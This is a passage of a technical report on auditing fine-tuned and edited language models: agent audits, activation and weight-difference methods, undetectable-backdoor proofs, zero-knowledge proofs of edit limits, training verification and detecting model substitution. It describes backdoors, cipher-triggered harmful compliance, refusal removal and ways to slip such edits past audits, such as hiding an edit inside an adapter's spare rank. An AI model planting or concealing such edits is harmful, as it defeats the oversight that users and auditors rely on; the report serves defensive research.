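One attack fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only when the user wrote them in a cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model couldn't decode the message, but the fine-tuned one replied with coded instructions.

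The researchers tested eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
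| Training data and prompts | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, prompts and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, prompts and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The 56.2% figure is imprecise because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Adding the summary lowered detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. A few high scores for harmless models could cause such swings. At a 5% false positive rate, detection rates for the three sets of tools are within three percentage points of each other.

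Some of the false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor could also get harmful answers out of a harmless model, which makes it hard to define a false positive.

Repeating the audit helped a lot. With only the training data and prompts available, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when a second agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated further. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so a company could easily afford to repeat the audit.

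### When there is no training data to read

All the best results relied on the training data, where the agent could see which cipher, trigger or unusual instruction to try. Without the data, the agent detected 1.4% of attacks by prompting the models and 19.4% by running the standard benchmark. The researchers did not test those two tools together.

A dataset-free edit leaves no training examples to inspect, and outside auditors seldom see the data behind an ordinary fine-tune. The results obtained without training data are therefore a better guide to what this kind of agent could do for outside auditors. They may be too pessimistic for a simple refusal removal, because the researchers chose attacks that are hard to detect with ordinary tests, whereas a model that openly complies with harmful requests would immediately do badly on the standard benchmark. But if someone computed an edit that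 took effect only after a secret phrase, the agent would have no clues to the phrase.

Egler and colleagues expect that access to the model's internals would improve detection. Other researchers have tested several ways of using that access, mostly without the training data.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the models before and after fine-tuning, but not the data used. The auditor:

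1. Runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. Subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages the differences over all the samples.
3. Converts the averages into lists of related tokens.
4. Adds an exaggerated version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday prompts, to see what it writes.

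The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages still reveal what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another model had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Reading that data would not reveal the trait, but the method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Egler's agent struggled most with an attack of this type, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

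The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had learned. A second language model graded the answers. By its grades, the agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

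These models were unusually easy to read because each was trained on examples of a single theme. The researchers suspect that a model trained this way overfits and leans towards the theme even when it is irrelevant. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A broad fine-tune, such as one that turns a base model into an assistant, would probably leave a weaker trace too.

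Minder and colleagues did not test calculated edits, but the mathematics gives some idea of how their method would perform. A ROME edit barely changes the model's response to text that doesn't mention the edited subject, so the average difference should be close to zero and the method would probably miss the edit. Refusal removal takes the same direction out of the model's activations for all text. Unless the activations for ordinary text have almost no component along that direction, the average difference should point largely along it, and the method might turn up words associated with refusing.

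### Turning a weight difference into words

An auditor can also try to interpret ΔW directly. Zhong and Raghunathan, who used its strongest directions to monitor models in use, tried this on released instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They found signs of what each developer had focused on, including mathematical problems, emoji, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They interpreted each direction by looking at the prompts that activated it most, so they could have missed a behaviour unrelated to any of their prompts.

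*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a method that doesn't need such prompts. It takes the strongest directions of ΔW in each layer, multiplies each by a matrix that approximates how the remaining layers would transform it on average, and converts the result into a ranked list of tokens. Researchers estimate this matrix once for each layer of the original model, using ordinary text and some unrelated tasks.

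Tests of the weight-based method used versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors whose triggers made the model give a fixed reply, bring up a particular topic, criticise a certain person or comply with harmful requests. The method's first ten tokens included a word naming the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the 12 settings used backdoors trained to leave less trace on ordinary prompts. That training largely defeated the Activation Difference Lens and a simpler method that compares the two models' output probabilities, but it had little effect on the weight-based method.

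The advantage depends on how the attacker hides the backdoor. On the original backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. Other forms of concealment defeated the weight-based methods but not those based on activations or outputs. No single method worked against both kinds of concealment, so an auditor with access to both models should compare their weights, activations and outputs.

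Even the 11 successes don't show that an auditor would have found the backdoors, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice one out-of-place word among several lists for every layer.

The researchers also trained a harmless control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and trigger but normal answers. A variant of the method, designed to find triggers, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The controls had also learned to recognise the string, even though it did nothing in them. An auditor who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to test what it does.

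### Detecting fine-tuning from a single checkpoint

These comparisons all require the original model. An auditor who doesn't have it can instead train a network that takes a model's weights as input and predicts whether someone has fine-tuned that model.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) represents a model as a graph whose weights label the connections between nodes. Reordering the hidden units, as in the lineage tests, therefore doesn't change the detector's prediction.

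Researchers trained 4,000 language models with 3 to 5 million weights on the works of Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, applying low-rank adapters to a random selection of matrices in each. The best detector classified 86.1% of the models correctly, while simpler networks that ignored the structure of the weights did no better than guessing.

The researchers used a second detector to locate the changed weights in models they had fine-tuned. It labelled 95.2% of the weights correctly, a large improvement on the score of about 76% from calling every weight unchanged.

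The results would be hard to reproduce at a useful scale, because the detector needs thousands of labelled models and nobody is likely to train thousands of 8-billion-weight models to audit one. All the edits were low-rank fine-tunes on the same new text, so the detector might not detect a merge or a fact edit. If it erred equally often on altered and unaltered models, it would wrongly flag about 140 of every 1,000 unaltered models.

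Knowing whether a model was fine-tuned may also not help an auditor much, because nearly all released assistants have been. The auditor wants to know whether the fine-tuning included something undisclosed. In a separate experiment on even smaller models, Wolanowsky and colleagues came a little closer to this by predicting what share of the training text came from Shakespeare, Wikipedia or a set of children's stories. The predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers describe all these tasks as small-scale proxies for real audits.

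### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could inspect a small network's raw weights and identify what the network had learned to do. Over the next three days, a team at the Alan Turing Institute checked and extended the results. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) includes four tests of whether this ability could help auditors.

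In the first two tests, Astra received the weights of two language models as plain text. Each model had 190 million weights. Astra could read and write files but couldn't run code. It knew that one of the models was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever its input contained the keyword "SUDO". The other two tests used pairs of low-rank adapters for a larger model.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
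|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would be right half the time and would get seven or more out of ten correct in about 17% of attempts, so the second result is not good evidence that Astra could detect the change. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 correct in about 1% of attempts. But the researchers made only two malicious adapters and two harmless ones, so Astra may have been responding to a quirk of those four.

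The perfect score is the least relevant to weight edits because the researchers trained that poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two differed everywhere. The model they poisoned afterwards was the clean model with small changes to all its weights, which is much closer to what an auditor would face.

Astra's explanations were also wrong. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had unusual weights and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The gibberish probably caused the unusual weights, because the researchers had drawn it from the entire vocabulary, including those tokens. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. Astra did not find the keyword in any run.

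A real audit would be harder in one respect, because the auditor wouldn't know that exactly one of two models was bad. The tests therefore don't measure how often Astra would flag a harmless model as bad. But an auditor could let Astra run code to subtract the weights and use the methods described above.

Language models were much better at explaining weights that no one had trained. In a single reply, Astra wrote a network that plays the computer game Breakout, choosing each weight itself. Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra then each translated the weights into an ordinary Python program. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

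This worked because the network had a simple design and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Training usually spreads a behaviour over far more weights. If someone wrote a small, simple rule into a model by hand, an auditor might be able to recover it from ΔW, although nobody has shown this for a large language model.

The researchers warn that these results are preliminary. Astra and Claude wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

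### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better tools may not find every undisclosed change. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly make the model approve anyone who changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

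The first construction works for any classifier and doesn't require the training data. The company adds a mechanism that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the mechanism overrides the classifier's answer. The bank doesn't have the company's private key, so it would practically never trigger the mechanism by accident.

This proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This holds even if the bank can query the original model as often as it likes and can read the altered model's weights.

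But the construction doesn't hide the mechanism. An auditor with both sets of weights could see that the company had added something, and where. The auditor might also recognise it as a signature check and explain how it works, without ever being able to set it off.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the weights leading into that layer are random numbers that training doesn't change. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. For networks based on cosines, these problems involve lattices (regular grids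 of points in many dimensions). For networks based on ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the problem is finding a sparse pattern in random data.

The proof doesn't cover large language models, which start with random weights and then go through long training. The researchers left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive that training. So the result rules out a universal test for backdoors, but doesn't show that any particular language model could contain an undetectable one.

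### What a clean reference changes

There is no clean reference to compare with in the second construction. The company planted the backdoor in the initial random numbers, so every checkpoint it saved would contain the backdoor. An honest model trained from other random numbers would differ in nearly all its weights, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

Auditors of weight edits are usually in a better position. If they have a signed copy of an open model from before the suspected edit, any change will appear in ΔW, however well the editor disguised its effect. A clean reference therefore removes the limit on detecting a change, but not the limit on finding an input that triggers it. ΔW also won't show a backdoor that the publisher planted before signing the reference.

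An auditor might try to remove a possible backdoor without finding it. More training may not remove it, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. Another method averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the trigger changes the input less than the alterations do, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

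### Why poisoned data is easier to study than a direct edit

Backdoors that an attacker installs through training data are easier to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model the secret rule for recognising triggers only by labelling training examples. If ordinary training can teach the model this rule from those labels, an auditor with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can train another model to learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn.

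Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models learned it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both groups of models did no better than guessing.

This doesn't help much with an undisclosed change of unknown kind, because the auditor needs examples of the trigger, and finding one is usually the hard part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights. Kaneko cites earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without using poisoned data.

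A dataset-free edit could contain a backdoor that its maker can trigger but an auditor can't. If a file is supposed to match a signed reference and doesn't, the auditor should therefore reject it, even if it behaves normally in every test.

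## Proving that a change stayed within declared limits

Rejecting every file that differs from its reference works only if the file was not supposed to change. A company that sells fine-tuned models has to change the weights, and its customers may want to know that it did only what it promised. If the customers have both the original and the edited weights, they can subtract one from the other to see what changed. If the company keeps the edited weights secret, it could give customers a cryptographic proof that the change stayed within agreed limits or that it came from a declared procedure.

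### How a proof can hide the weights

Shang and Chen proposed the first kind of proof in 2026, for cases such as a cloud service that promises a rank-four adapter but makes a larger change. They call the goal fine-tuning integrity. The developer commits to both the base weights and the edited weights. A commitment fixes the weights much as a hash does, but it also mixes in secret random numbers so that nobody can use it to test a guess at the weights.

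The two sides also agree on a policy that sets a limit for each block of the model. The limit can apply to the size of ΔW, its rank, or the number of entries that change. The developer then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights obey the policy, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

Each proof depends on random numbers that the developer doesn't know when making the commitments. The auditor can choose these numbers afterwards, or the developer can calculate them by hashing the commitments. Hashing makes the numbers unpredictable and lets anyone check the proof later.

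### The rank limit

To prove that ΔW has rank one, the developer has to show that a column and a row exist whose product is ΔW. The example at the start of this report used the column (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and the row (2, 0, 1). The developer turns each list into a polynomial, using its numbers as coefficients:

f(X) = 0.1 + 0.2X − 0.1X²

g(Y) = 2 + Y²

The matrix ΔW becomes a polynomial in X and Y, with the entry in row i and column j multiplying Xⁱ⁻¹Yʲ⁻¹. If the claim is true, this polynomial equals f(X) × g(Y) everywhere, so the auditor needs to check only one random point. At X = 2 and Y = 3, f is 0.1 and g is 11, so their product is 1.1. Evaluating the polynomial for ΔW at the same point also gives 1.1.

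If the developer had secretly added 0.5 to the middle entry, ΔW would have rank two, the sum over ΔW would be 4.1, and the check would fail. A false claim can pass at an unlucky point, but the real system draws from more than 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so the chance is below 1 in 2²⁴³ for matrices of ordinary size. For a limit of rank eight, the developer commits to eight pairs of polynomials and the auditor checks their sum.

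The check is exact, so an honest developer can fail it because of rounding. When someone adds a low-rank adapter to a weight matrix and saves the result in bf16, the rounding errors give the weight change ΔW nearly full rank. In Shang and Chen's tests, the rank proof rejected updates with eight extra directions, no matter how weak those directions were, and it would reject rounding errors for the same reason. The developer would have to commit to the adapter separately, or store the weights precisely enough for the sum to be exact.

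### The limit on changed entries

Here the developer commits to two lists, each as long as the block. One marks the entries that changed, and the other gives the size of each change. The developer proves that the first list has at most k marks and that the second is zero wherever there is no mark.

The auditor still has to know that the lists are complete. The check multiplies every weight by its own random number and adds up the results, using the same random numbers for the base and the edited model. The difference between the two totals should equal the sum of the declared changes, each multiplied by the random number for its weight. If the developer left out even one changed weight, that difference and that sum would almost certainly not match.

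### Whether the norm limit holds

The third construction limits the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of ΔW's size. It uses sums in which each entry of ΔW gets a random plus or minus sign. If the entries are 3 and 4, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7. The squares of these sums average 25, which is 3² + 4², the square of the norm. The sums can therefore be used to estimate the norm without revealing the entries.

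The Frobenius norm of an edit ΔW is never smaller than its spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of ΔW and limits how far the edit can move any output of the matrix. A valid proof that the Frobenius norm is within a limit therefore caps the spectral norm too. But a developer who promised only a small spectral norm could keep that promise and still fail a test that measures the Frobenius norm, which can be 64 times the spectral norm in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Shang and Chen avoid this problem by stating both their limit and their soundness theorem for the Frobenius norm.

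The construction has a different problem. It accepts a change if none of the random sums exceeds

τ = ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where ε is the limit, m the number of sums and δ the permitted error rate. The prototype used m = 40 and δ = 0.005, which makes τ about 4.4ε. Changes within the limit nearly always pass, as they should. According to the theorem, changes larger than about 1.35ε should nearly always fail.

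Checking random sums of the weight changes can miss a change that exceeds the declared limit ε. If the developer changes a single weight by 4.3ε, every random sum is either 4.3ε or −4.3ε, and the change always passes. The theorem's proof is wrong because it uses an inequality that limits how often a sum is large as if it limited how often a sum is small.

Spreading the change over the whole matrix makes it only slightly easier to detect. At 1.5ε, the chance that at least one of 40 sums exceeds the threshold is about 13%. Shang and Chen report that their prototype rejected 498 of 500 such changes, so it presumably used a stricter test than the published one. The published test would catch an evenly spread change 99.5% of the time only if the change were almost three times the limit.

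Averaging the squares of the sums would probably fix this, because it estimates the squared norm directly, whether the change is spread out or concentrated. With about 100 sums, a test using this average could distinguish a change at the limit from a change 1.5 times as large, with an error rate below 1% in each direction.

An error rate that would be fine in a statistical test may be too high for a cryptographic proof. If the developer calculates the random numbers from the commitments, it can make new commitments and try again until a forbidden change passes. At the prototype's reported rate of two acceptances in 500, this would take about 250 attempts, or 80 minutes for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the random numbers, or by demanding a far lower error rate.

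### What the prototype measured

These are the results for one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Limit | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, with 40 random sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| At most 100 changed entries | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

The proofs stayed the same size for matrices from 1,024 to 8,192 rows, but the time to produce them grew with the number of entries. At the same rate, producing rank proofs for a model with 8 billion weights would take nearly four hours on the same workstation, though the developer could process many blocks at once.

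The only real model in this evaluation was GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Shang and Chen fine-tuned it with a rank-eight adapter, then set limits on the change: rank eight for the attention matrices, a norm of 3.0 for the feedforward matrices and 200 changed entries for the token embedding. The complete proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight difference. It took 6.2 minutes to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. When they lowered the rank limit to four, all 48 attention matrices failed.

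The layers without adapters had also changed, by norms of 0.3 to 2.9. Those changes fall within a limit of 3.0, but an ordinary adapter run freezes these layers, so an auditor would want to know why they changed.

The timings are also provisional, because the prototype simulates its polynomial commitments instead of carrying out the full cryptography. Another version of the paper reports a 3.8 MB proof for a 7-billion-weight model, which took 8.2 minutes to produce on one A100 graphics processor. But in that version, checking a norm proof takes 14 milliseconds, about 36 times the figure above, so neither set of timings reliably shows how fast a finished system would be.

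### Whether short proofs need such limits

Shang and Chen also argue that a short proof is possible only for changes with some structure. They consider a policy that lets the developer change any weights by any amount, as long as the share of weights changed does not exceed a fixed limit below one quarter. Their theorem states that, under this policy, a proof of compliance that can withstand a cheater with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to the total number of weights.

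The argument for the theorem doesn't work. It relies on the claim that two people with one checkpoint each must exchange about n bits to tell whether the checkpoints differ in at most t weights or at least 3t. But the theorem allows a small chance of error, so one of them can send 100 randomly chosen weights and the other can count the mismatches. If t is a tenth of the weights, there should be about 10 mismatches when t weights differ and about 30 when 3t do. A cut-off of 20 would be wrong less than 2% of the time for a model of any size. The argument also assumes that whoever produces the proof has only one checkpoint, whereas a real developer has both.

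Even a correct version of the theorem would not rule out short proofs in practice, because real developers have limited computing power. General-purpose proof systems can already handle arbitrary conditions under that assumption. One of them, Groth16, can prove the norm condition in only 192 bytes. But Shang and Chen estimate that producing the proof for a single 4,096-row matrix takes about 11 hours, which is the practical reason to prefer a specialised method.

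### Whether harmful edits exceed the limits

A policy that limits the size or rank of a weight change is useful for safety only if harmful edits tend to violate it. Shang and Chen argue that they do, because ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes of low effective rank, while planting a backdoor or removing safety training typically requires coordinated changes across many layers or large changes in particular directions.

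A limit of rank eight would accept basic refusal removal and ROME edits, both described earlier in this report, because they are rank-one. It would reject most legitimate full fine-tunes, because they change weights in nearly every direction.

A developer could also hide such an edit inside an otherwise legitimate adapter. If the rank limit is eight, the developer can train an adapter of rank seven and use the remaining direction to remove refusals. Shang and Chen suggest allowing twice the training rank when the auditor doesn't know the fine-tuning method, which would leave even more room for hidden edits.

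Size limits have the same weakness. The recommended norm limit is two to three times the size of a legitimate update. Removing refusals often changes a matrix less than instruction tuning does, so the change would usually fall within the limit.

Limits on the number of changed entries are harder to evade, because a rank-one edit usually changes most entries of a matrix, but they would also rule out nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. A more practical policy would name the matrices that must not change. If a company promised to adapt only the attention matrices, for example, a ROME edit would break that promise because it changes a feedforward matrix. The usual form of refusal removal would also break it, though an editor could try to remove refusals using the attention matrices alone.

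Some harmful edits exceed the declared limits, such as a MEMIT edit that changes a thousand facts at once. Others stay within them, so Shang and Chen recommend also testing the model's behaviour.

### Proving which training took place

The second kind of proof covers the process instead of its result. An early approach requires the developer to trust the auditor with everything. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, proposed that developers hand over their training data, code and saved checkpoints. The auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the training and calculates:

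error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average of ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's own result. The double bars stand for the size of a difference. The error is never exactly zero on ordinary hardware, so the auditor sets a tolerance.

Repeating all the training would take as much compute as the original run. Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less, which relies on a model briefly overfitting to text it has just seen. The auditor measures how much better the model became at predicting each declared example during a stretch of training, and compares this with its improvement on unseen text. Suppose the improvement is below some low cut-off for 10% of the unseen passages. If the developer trained on all the declared examples, very few of them should fall below that cut-off. If 4% of the declared examples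 do, the developer could have skipped at most about 40% of them.

A dishonest developer might also invent a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. To make this harder, the scheme derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself, so changing the data changes both. The designers tested their methods against the attacks known at the time but don't claim the methods are provably secure.

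*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check each training step as it happens. The auditor starts from the same weights as the developer, uses the declared batch of data, and recomputes the update for only the last layer or last few. If the result is further from the developer's weights than honest reruns usually are, the auditor rejects the step.

They tested this on backdoors in four small language models. In most of the models, the last layer alone showed a clear difference when a tenth of the batch was poisoned. In Llama 3.2 1B, detecting the difference required poisoning half the batch or checking several more layers. If the developer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance more than tripled. But the method assumes that both sides have identical hardware, and it works poorly for low-rank adapters because they leave the last layer unchanged.

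Both schemes show the auditor the weights and the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that hides both. The developer commits to the dataset, starts from random or public pre-trained weights, produces a zero-knowledge proof for every batch, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can then ask a question about the data or the weights, such as whether the training set contains a particular copyrighted work, and the developer answers with another proof. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data.

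Proving each step takes much longer than running it. Proving one training step of a small image classifier on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and each extra binary digit of precision nearly doubled the time. VeriLoRA, a newer system for low-rank adapters, proves one step on a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds. At that rate, a fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

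*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to verify the largest training runs. The developer would commit to the data, architecture and starting weights before the run, and to intermediate results during it. Separate devices would record the traffic between computers so that the developer couldn't invent a run. The auditor would pick random steps, and the developer would prove only a sample of the calculations in each.

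| Scheme | What the auditor sees | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints | Language models with up to a billion weights | From 1.3% of the training compute |
| Seddik and colleagues | The data, settings and weights for each step | Language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | At best, a third of the training time |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Commitments, proofs and the architecture | Small image classifiers and a recommender | From $108 and $10; about 10 ms to check each proof |
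| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Commitments, proofs and records of network traffic | Nothing yet | An estimated 2–10% of the training cost |

The last row describes a plan with 13 unsolved problems, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think could lead to a deployable prototype in about 36 months. Most of the estimated overhead comes from forcing graphics processors to give exactly the same result every time, which they put at 1.6 to 8.2% of a run. The riskiest problem is proving that the backward pass was computed correctly for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use, since VeriLoRA and similar systems prove a simplified version. The plan covers only the pre-training of dense models and leaves out reinforcement learning.

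### Why small late changes can escape

A calculated edit at the end of training is a hard case for most of these schemes. Choi and colleagues expect an efficient check to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one by only a few examples, and a fact edit or a merge may use even less data.

Repeating the training can catch such an edit, but only if the auditor picks the stretch that contains it and the edit is larger than the tolerance. The tolerance is a fraction of the distance the weights moved during that stretch. If they moved by 10 units and the auditor accepts an error of 1%, an edit of size 0.1 can pass. The auditor should therefore always repeat the last stretch before release, and ask the developer to save a checkpoint near the end of training to keep that stretch short.

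A more serious problem with checking only the last layers is that it can miss edits to earlier ones. A developer could run a training step honestly, make a ROME edit in a middle layer, and report the resulting weights. The last layers would match the auditor's calculation. The auditor would then start the next step from the edited weights, so the edit would never appear as a difference.

The frontier proposal relies on samples of each calculation. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random ones will almost certainly catch an error. If only one entry in 4,096 were wrong, as when someone alters a single row of a matrix, the same check would miss it about a third of the time, even if the auditor had picked the right step and matrix.

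ZKAudit covers the whole run because the developer has to prove every step. If the developer edits the weights after the run, they no longer match the final commitment. But the auditor can only notice the mismatch by knowing which weights the developer deployed, and a commitment alone doesn't show which weights a hosted service is running.

### Repeating a declared edit

If the auditor can see the deployed checkpoint, a calculated edit can be easier to check than training, because repeating it is so cheap. Suppose a developer declares that it made one ROME edit to an open model and nothing else. The auditor has the signed base weights, the edited sentence, the background statistics, the code and its settings. The check has four steps:

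1. Run the code on the base weights.
2. Subtract the result from the deployed checkpoint to get a residual.
3. Confirm that the residual is zero in every matrix the edit should not have touched.
4. In the edited matrix, compare the residual with the size of the declared edit.

With the small matrices from the start of this report, the result might look like this:

```
recomputed            deployed               residual
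 2.2   0    1.1        2.201  0    1.1       0.001  0    0
 1.4   3    0.2        1.4    3    0.2       0      0    0
-0.2   1    1.9       -0.2    1    1.899     0      0   -0.001
```

The residual has a size of 0.0014 and the edit a size of about 0.548, so the error is 0.26% by the formula above. To decide whether that is acceptable, the auditor can repeat the edit several times on different machines and see how much the results vary. If the variation supports a tolerance of 1%, for example, the error is within it.

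Suppose the developer had also secretly raised the middle entry from 3 to 3.05. The error would rise to 9.1%, and the check would fail. If the developer had raised it by only 0.004, the error would be 0.77% and the check would pass. The tolerance therefore determines how large a second edit can be without failing the check.

How much tolerance an auditor needs depends on the edit. A merge is simple arithmetic, so recomputing it with the same formula, number format and order of operations should give a bit-for-bit match, and the auditor can then reject any difference. ROME runs a short optimisation, and refusal removal averages a model's activations. Both can give slightly different results on another processor.

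The developer can remove most of this uncertainty by supplying the vectors it calculated. For a rank-one edit to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, these take up only about 32 KB. The auditor adds their product to the base matrix and checks that the result exactly matches the deployed matrix. The auditor also checks that the vectors are close to those the declared inputs produce. A second edit could then go undetected only as a small distortion of the supplied vectors.

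Without the vectors, the auditor can still examine the pattern of the residual. In a matrix of this size, the strongest direction of pure rounding noise holds about 0.1% of the energy. A hidden rank-one edit a tenth as large as the noise would raise this to about 1%. But rerunning ROME with no hidden edit can also leave a rank-one residual, because a slightly different target changes the column and leaves the row the same. A residual along the declared row is therefore probably harmless, but one along any other row needs an explanation.

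A match proves that the deployed weights equal the base weights plus the declared edit, to within the tolerance. It doesn't prove that the developer used the declared inputs, since another calculation could give the same weights, but the model would behave the same either way. A match also doesn't show that the edit is safe or that the base model was free of backdoors.

If the match fails, the auditor can reject the file and also use the residual to decide what to test next. The residual is approximately the undeclared edit alone. If it has rank one in many layers, the auditor can test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it is confined to one matrix in a middle layer, the auditor can look for a second edited fact.

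## Checking the model behind a hosted service

An auditor who has verified a checkpoint may still not know which model answers users, because the company could be running a different one. It might substitute a cheaper model to save money, or an edited copy of the approved checkpoint. Researchers have mostly studied how to detect cheaper models, but similar tests might also detect an edited checkpoint.

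### The 2025 study of model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the service runs the model it advertises, and the auditor rejects this if the replies differ too much from what that model would write. The test's power is the probability that it catches a dishonest company. A test with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 5% is worthless because it flags honest and dishonest companies equally often.

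The researchers considered companies that serve a quantised copy, answer a random share of prompts with another model, or recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. They tried several tests.

**Comparing texts.** An existing test measures how much the service's replies, as a group, differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. On smaller models, it detected a substitute model less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, even when every reply came from the substitute. It did better on larger models, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the substitute.

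Mixing in the genuine model's answers makes a substitute much harder to detect. Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "7" 60% of the time and the substitute does so 40% of the time. If the substitute handles a fifth of the requests, the service answers "7" 56% of the time. The difference from the genuine model is then 4 percentage points instead of 20, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many requests to detect it.

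Quantised models scored almost the same as the originals on benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On the harder GPQA questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A company that doesn't publish its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also blame a low score on that setting. If the company recognises the benchmark questions, it can send them all to the genuine model and pass.

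**Exact matching.** Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the outputs never matched exactly. In principle, a model that always picks the most likely next token should give the same reply everywhere, but small numerical differences between processors and software are enough to change a token, and then the rest of the reply changes too.

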